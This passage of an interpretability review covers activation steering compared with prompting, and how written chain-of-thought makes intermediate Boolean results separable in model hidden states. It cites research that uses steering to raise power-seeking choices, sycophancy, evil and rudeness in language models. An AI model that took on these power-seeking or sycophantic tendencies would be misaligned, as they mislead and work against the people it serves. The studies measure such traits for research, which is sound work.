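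Moving a hidden state in a straight line can also take it through regions that the model never normally uses. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) moved hidden states in Llama-3.1-8B from one weekday to another, either in a straight line or along a curve fitted through the days. If the days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre, far from every day. The model's answer moved through Tuesday and Wednesday along the curve, but jumped along the straight line.

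Averaged over weekdays, months, letters and ages, the straight path produced outputs 2.8 times as far from the model's normal outputs as the curve did. Both paths end at the same point, so the curve is better only at the steps in between. Following the curve also requires knowing how the values are arranged, which is harder for a trait such as politeness.

For such traits, the evidence for curved steering is mixed. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared a fixed direction with a method that adapts the direction and size of the push to each hidden state, testing eight traits in two models with at most 4 billion parameters. The curved method had the larger effect in ten of the sixteen comparisons, the fixed direction had the larger effect in five, and they tied in one. In Llama-3.2-1B, the curved method raised power-seeking choices by 47 percentage points, compared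 with 16 for the fixed direction, but it raised the rudeness score by only 26 points, compared with 86. In *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026), a trained model moves hidden states in several small steps. The paths start in a direction shared by all concepts, then bend towards a region specific to each one.

### Steering compared with prompting

Heyman and Vandeputte compared steering to instructions on three traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination. The table shows how strongly the trait appeared, on a scale of 0 to 100, when the steered text was as coherent as the prompted text.

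| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed vector from averages, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Variable strength, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained fixed vectors, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Variable strength, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Instruction | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

The usual fixed vector, applied at a single layer, steers the output much less effectively than the instruction does. Trained vectors applied at every layer close most of that gap, even when their strength is the same for every token. Using only one layer therefore seems to limit the usual vector more than using the same strength for every token.

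Steering works less well when the instruction has specific content. In tests of formatting instructions on four models, steering with a trained fixed vector at one layer gave 11 to 19% accuracy, compared with 7 to 12% without steering and 62 to 86% with the written instruction. Some of these instructions include a detail, such as the number of sections, that a single vector for "several sections" can't specify.

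*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found a similar divide. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8 and prompting Llama 3.1 8B scored 87.9. For imitating public figures, steering scored 51.4 and prompting scored 89.1. The paper suggests that a vector can strengthen a tendency but doesn't easily bring in knowledge that isn't already active in the context.

Results also depend on how researchers obtain the vector. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) trained a shift for each of 500 concepts in Gemma 2 2B. On a 0-to-2 scale for concept presence, relevance and fluency, the trained shifts scored 0.867, close to the 0.914 of small weight updates (LoRA). Some of the poor results for fixed vectors may therefore come from using a difference of averages instead of training the vector for the task.

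Even so, *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) concludes from earlier comparisons that prompting still matches or beats common steering methods when text quality matters. In the formatting tests, adding variable-strength steering at one layer to the written instruction raised accuracy to 83–93% but slightly reduced coherence in all four models.

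## When does written reasoning make intermediate results separable?

A prompt that asks a model to work step by step gives it more computation and more context. Each token the model writes becomes part of its input and starts a new pass through all the layers. Researchers call the text written before the answer a *chain of thought*. As this text grows, separability can change from token to token as well as from layer to layer.

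Writing down an intermediate result also makes it available to earlier layers. Suppose a value first appears in a hidden state after layer 20. At later positions, only attention in layers 21 and above can read it from that state. If the model writes the value, its embedding enters at the first layer, and every layer at later positions can use it.

Written reasoning matters for evaluating nested expressions such as ((True and False) or (True xor True)). *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023) uses the difficulty of this task to prove a limit on transformers with a fixed number of layers. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that transformers can overcome a closely related limit by writing a number of steps proportional to the input's length. The proofs assume that two classes of problems, TC⁰ and NC¹, differ, which most experts believe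 but nobody has proved.

These limits apply to expressions of unlimited size, so they don't rule out a 32-layer model evaluating five levels of nesting in one pass. A model can also make more passes without writing any steps, by running the same layers repeatedly. In *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026), a transformer that did this was trained on expressions with up to eight levels and was still over 90% accurate at fourteen.

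### A pulse for each intermediate result

Chun and colleagues examined what happens inside a model while it evaluates such expressions in writing. Each of their 256 expressions is a tree with five levels and 31 nodes. A node applies "and", "or" or "xor" to the two values below it. The top node gives the answer, which is true in half of the expressions, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The main model, Ministral 3 8B Reasoning, got 99.2% of the final answers right with written reasoning and 59% when it had to answer immediately.

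The prompt required the model to start at the bottom of the tree and write, for each node, a header with the node's number, a line beginning "Logic:" with the expression, and a line beginning "Result:" with the value. The researchers took hidden states at the last token of the header and of the two labels, so the colon after "Result" is the last position before the value appears. At each position, they sorted the 256 hidden states by whether a given node was true or false and computed the manifold capacity of the two groups.

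In layer 20, the capacity for a node began to rise when the model reached that node, peaked just before the model wrote the result, and then fell back close to its baseline. It peaked again, more weakly, when the model evaluated the parent node, which uses that result. In a 15-node version of the task, node 11 uses the value of node 5, so the model writes five other results between the two peaks.

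The fall in capacity between the peaks occurs in the hidden states of later tokens. Because of the causal mask, the hidden states at node 5's result never change once the model has computed them, so the two groups stay separable there. Chun and colleagues describe the value as erased from the residual stream between the peaks, but each token has its own residual stream.

Capacity for the value starts to rise in layers 13 to 15, at the header and the "Logic" label. At the colon after "Result", it is higher in all layers. Once the model has written the value, capacity is still raised in the early layers at the next few tokens, probably because those layers have just read the value from the text. At these tokens, capacity drops in layers 13 to 15 and stays low in the layers above.

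### How the parent gets its values

Attention probably retrieves the values the model wrote earlier. While the model evaluates a parent, heads in layer 20 attend strongly to the lines where it wrote the children's results. Children that receive more attention have higher capacity at the parent, with a correlation of 0.72. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) constructs a transformer that works this way. Its attention heads retrieve the written values, and a feed-forward layer combines them. For "xor", the combining step has to be nonlinear.

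A correlation between attention and capacity doesn't establish this mechanism in Ministral. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026), which studied models that reason in hidden vectors instead of words, says heavy attention to the reasoning positions can be a by-product.

When the model evaluates a parent, the true and false cases of the left child separate along nearly the same direction wherever the parent is in the tree. The right child's cases separate along a different direction, slightly opposed to the left child's. The model therefore seems to apply one local rule throughout the tree. The direction that separates a node's true and false cases at its own result is mostly at right angles to the direction that separates them when the model evaluates its parent.

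### Kept but not ready for use?

A linear probe, in this case a support vector machine trained on the same hidden states, could still identify a node's value in new expressions with more than 90% accuracy while the model worked on the next two nodes, even though capacity was already close to its baseline. Chun and colleagues conclude that high probe accuracy indicates *retention*, meaning that the value is still present, while high capacity indicates *readiness*, meaning that the value is arranged so that the next computation can easily use it. On this account, the model stops keeping a value in that easily used form after each step to save room.

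They also suggest that the model rotates a finished value out of the subspace it uses for computing. Rotation alone can't explain the drop in capacity, because rotating all the hidden states around the origin leaves capacity unchanged. Adding the same vector to all the hidden states could lower capacity without affecting the probe, and the hidden states at a header and at a "Result" label may well differ by such a shift.

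Capacity also falls when a value becomes faint compared with everything else in the hidden state. Suppose there are 256 hidden states, half for each value of a node. Each has an entry of +m or −m along one shared direction, plus a vector of length 1 in a direction that no other state uses. A support vector machine trained on these states classifies every new state of the same kind correctly, however small m is, because it gives no weight to directions it has never seen. An approximate calculation gives these capacities:

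| Strength of the value, m | Capacity | Probe accuracy on new states |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 100% |
| 0.05 | 0.019 | 100% |
| 0 | 0.016 | 50% |

Making the value ten times weaker reduces capacity almost to its baseline, while the probe remains perfectly accurate. *Statistical Mechanics of Neural Processing of Object Manifolds* (2021) describes the same dependence in general terms, explaining that a class occupies more effective dimensions as its points spread out relative to its centre.

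A faint value can still be harder for a later neuron to use, because the neuron needs larger weights to respond to it. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) offers some support for this. In six models, steering worked better where capacity was higher, with correlations between 0.47 and 0.76. But a simple signal-to-noise ratio predicted steerability better in every model, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.82. Steerability may therefore depend only on how strongly a feature stands out.

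The idea that the model needs to save room is harder to defend for this task, because 31 true-or-false values need at most 31 directions and Ministral's hidden states have 4,096 entries. Chun and colleagues estimate that the hidden states vary in only about ten dimensions throughout the reasoning. The model may not need the value of node 5 while it works on node 7. If so, the probe may be detecting a trace that attention carries over from the recent text.

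### Is the model only preparing to write the value?

In the normal format, the model writes the children's values in the parent's "Logic" line, for example "True and True", so the second peak could reflect the model preparing to write those words. To test this, Chun and colleagues told the model to write only the children's numbers. In a stricter variant, they told it to replace the whole expression with asterisks. The children's capacity still rose when the model evaluated the parent, with no significant difference from the normal format in the first variant.

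So the second peak doesn't depend on writing the children's values again. However, the model had already written them in the children's own "Result" lines, where attention could still find them. The asterisks also give the model extra positions for computation, a use of meaningless tokens that *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) investigates. With the expressions masked, the model made more mistakes near the top of the tree, where capacity was also lower. Chun and colleagues take the first variant to confirm that separable child values are necessary for computing the parent, but it shows only that the two occur together.

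The parent's own value might also cause the second peak. If the inputs are random, a child has the same value as its "and" or "or" parent in three quarters of cases, so separating the parent's values would partly separate the child's. But then the left and right children should separate along similar directions, and their directions point slightly apart.

The first peak is more ambiguous, because the model always writes the node's value right after the colon. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) show in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* that such a position can be misleading. They gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers and looked at the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate. A classifier trained to predict the next candidate was right 96.6% of the time, but one trained to predict the model's final answer was right only 22.1% of the time, where chance was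 18.6%. When Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions, however, the final answer was easier to decode than the next option the model would mention.

In the Boolean trees, the next word after the colon is the computed value, so measuring capacity at the colon can't show whether the representation reflects the computed value or just the next word. All nodes separate along one shared direction there, as expected if the model were preparing to write "True" or "False". The rise in capacity at the header and the "Logic" label is better evidence of computation, because other text comes between those points and the value.

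Other tasks show similar timing. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to say whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence, and probed its hidden states as it counted. The probe gave the right answer a probability of around 50% until the last digit, then over 90%. For simpler questions, such as general knowledge ones, early hidden states already roughly indicated the answer.

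Probes can be used to identify the kind of reasoning step rather than the value it produces. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* reports that probes could distinguish eight kinds of reasoning operation in Qwen3-8B with AUCs of 0.927 to 0.998, most clearly in the middle layers. Different operations tend to use different words, so the probes may partly be detecting wording rather than reasoning.

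### Does the pulse appear elsewhere?

Chun and colleagues repeated the tree experiment with two other models and added a task in ordinary prose. A short text describes an applicant, and the model checks age, income, credit score and savings against thresholds. It combines the first two results with "and" or "or", does the same with the last two, and then combines those two results to decide whether the applicant is eligible, which makes seven nodes in total. In one variant the model couldn't mention the earlier results when combining them, and in another it wrote free sentences with only a short label in front.

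| Task and prompt | Model | All nodes right | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees, strict format | Ministral 3 8B Reasoning | 98% | 99% |
| Trees, strict format | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 95% | 97% |
| Trees, strict format | gpt-oss-20b | 66% | 78% |
| Eligibility, strict format | Ministral 3 8B Reasoning | 100% | 100% |
| Eligibility, earlier results masked | Ministral 3 8B Reasoning | 100% | 100% |
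| Eligibility, free sentences | Ministral 3 8B Reasoning | 77% | 83% |
| Eligibility, free sentences | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 43% | 65% |

Both peaks appeared in every row. The free sentences show that the pattern doesn't depend on the rigid template, and the masked variant is more convincing here than with the trees because the model made no mistakes. The last row is the weakest evidence for a link between the pulse and correct reasoning, because Qwen2.5-7B showed the pattern even though it got all seven nodes right in fewer than half of the cases. The researchers sorted hidden states by the true value of each node rather than by what the model wrote, so its mistakes add noise to the measurement.

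Even the prose task has a small, fixed set of yes-or-no results. Chun and colleagues leave open whether models with 70 billion parameters or more behave the same way, and whether the pattern appears in less structured reasoning. Measuring capacity would also miss any intermediate result that a model stores in a nonlinear form.

### What interventions add

Chun and colleagues changed the prompt but never a hidden state, so their evidence that the model uses the separated values is correlational. The best causal evidence about written steps comes from simpler arithmetic. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2024) used problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". Before Qwen2.5-7B began to write, linear probes read B with at most 50.5% accuracy and A with 17.9%. Both accuracies rose to nearly 100% during the written reasoning.

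They then replaced blocks of hidden states with those from a different problem. Replacing the states at the line "B = 2 + 3" in the model's reasoning changed the next result to the other problem's value. Replacing them at the same equation in the problem statement had almost no effect, though it had a weak effect in other model families. The problem statement could still have mattered earlier, before the model copied the equation into its reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) edited the written values directly, and the final answers often changed to match. Models therefore use the steps they write in these tasks, at least in part.

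Hidden states from written reasoning can also be useful without the text. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) took single hidden states from a model's reasoning about school mathematics problems and inserted them at the last token of a prompt that asked only for the answer. Some of them led to the right answer even when the written reasoning had ended in a wrong one. In a follow-up, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used such states to find a direction for each question. Using this direction to rotate one hidden state gave more right answers than the written reasoning, with far fewer tokens. But finding the direction involves sorting the states by the results of inserting them, which seems to require knowing the right answer.

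An exploratory test by Han and colleagues is the intervention closest to the pulse. Just before Qwen3.5-4B named one candidate, they replaced its layer-20 hidden state with the one from just before it named another. The model then named the other candidate in 70% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. Its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without any replacement. The hidden state before a word therefore strongly influences that word, as expected. In the Boolean trees, a wrong value for a child could change the parent's result. The swap gives no evidence about such an effect, because it replaced the whole hidden state and the model can name a candidate without committing to it.
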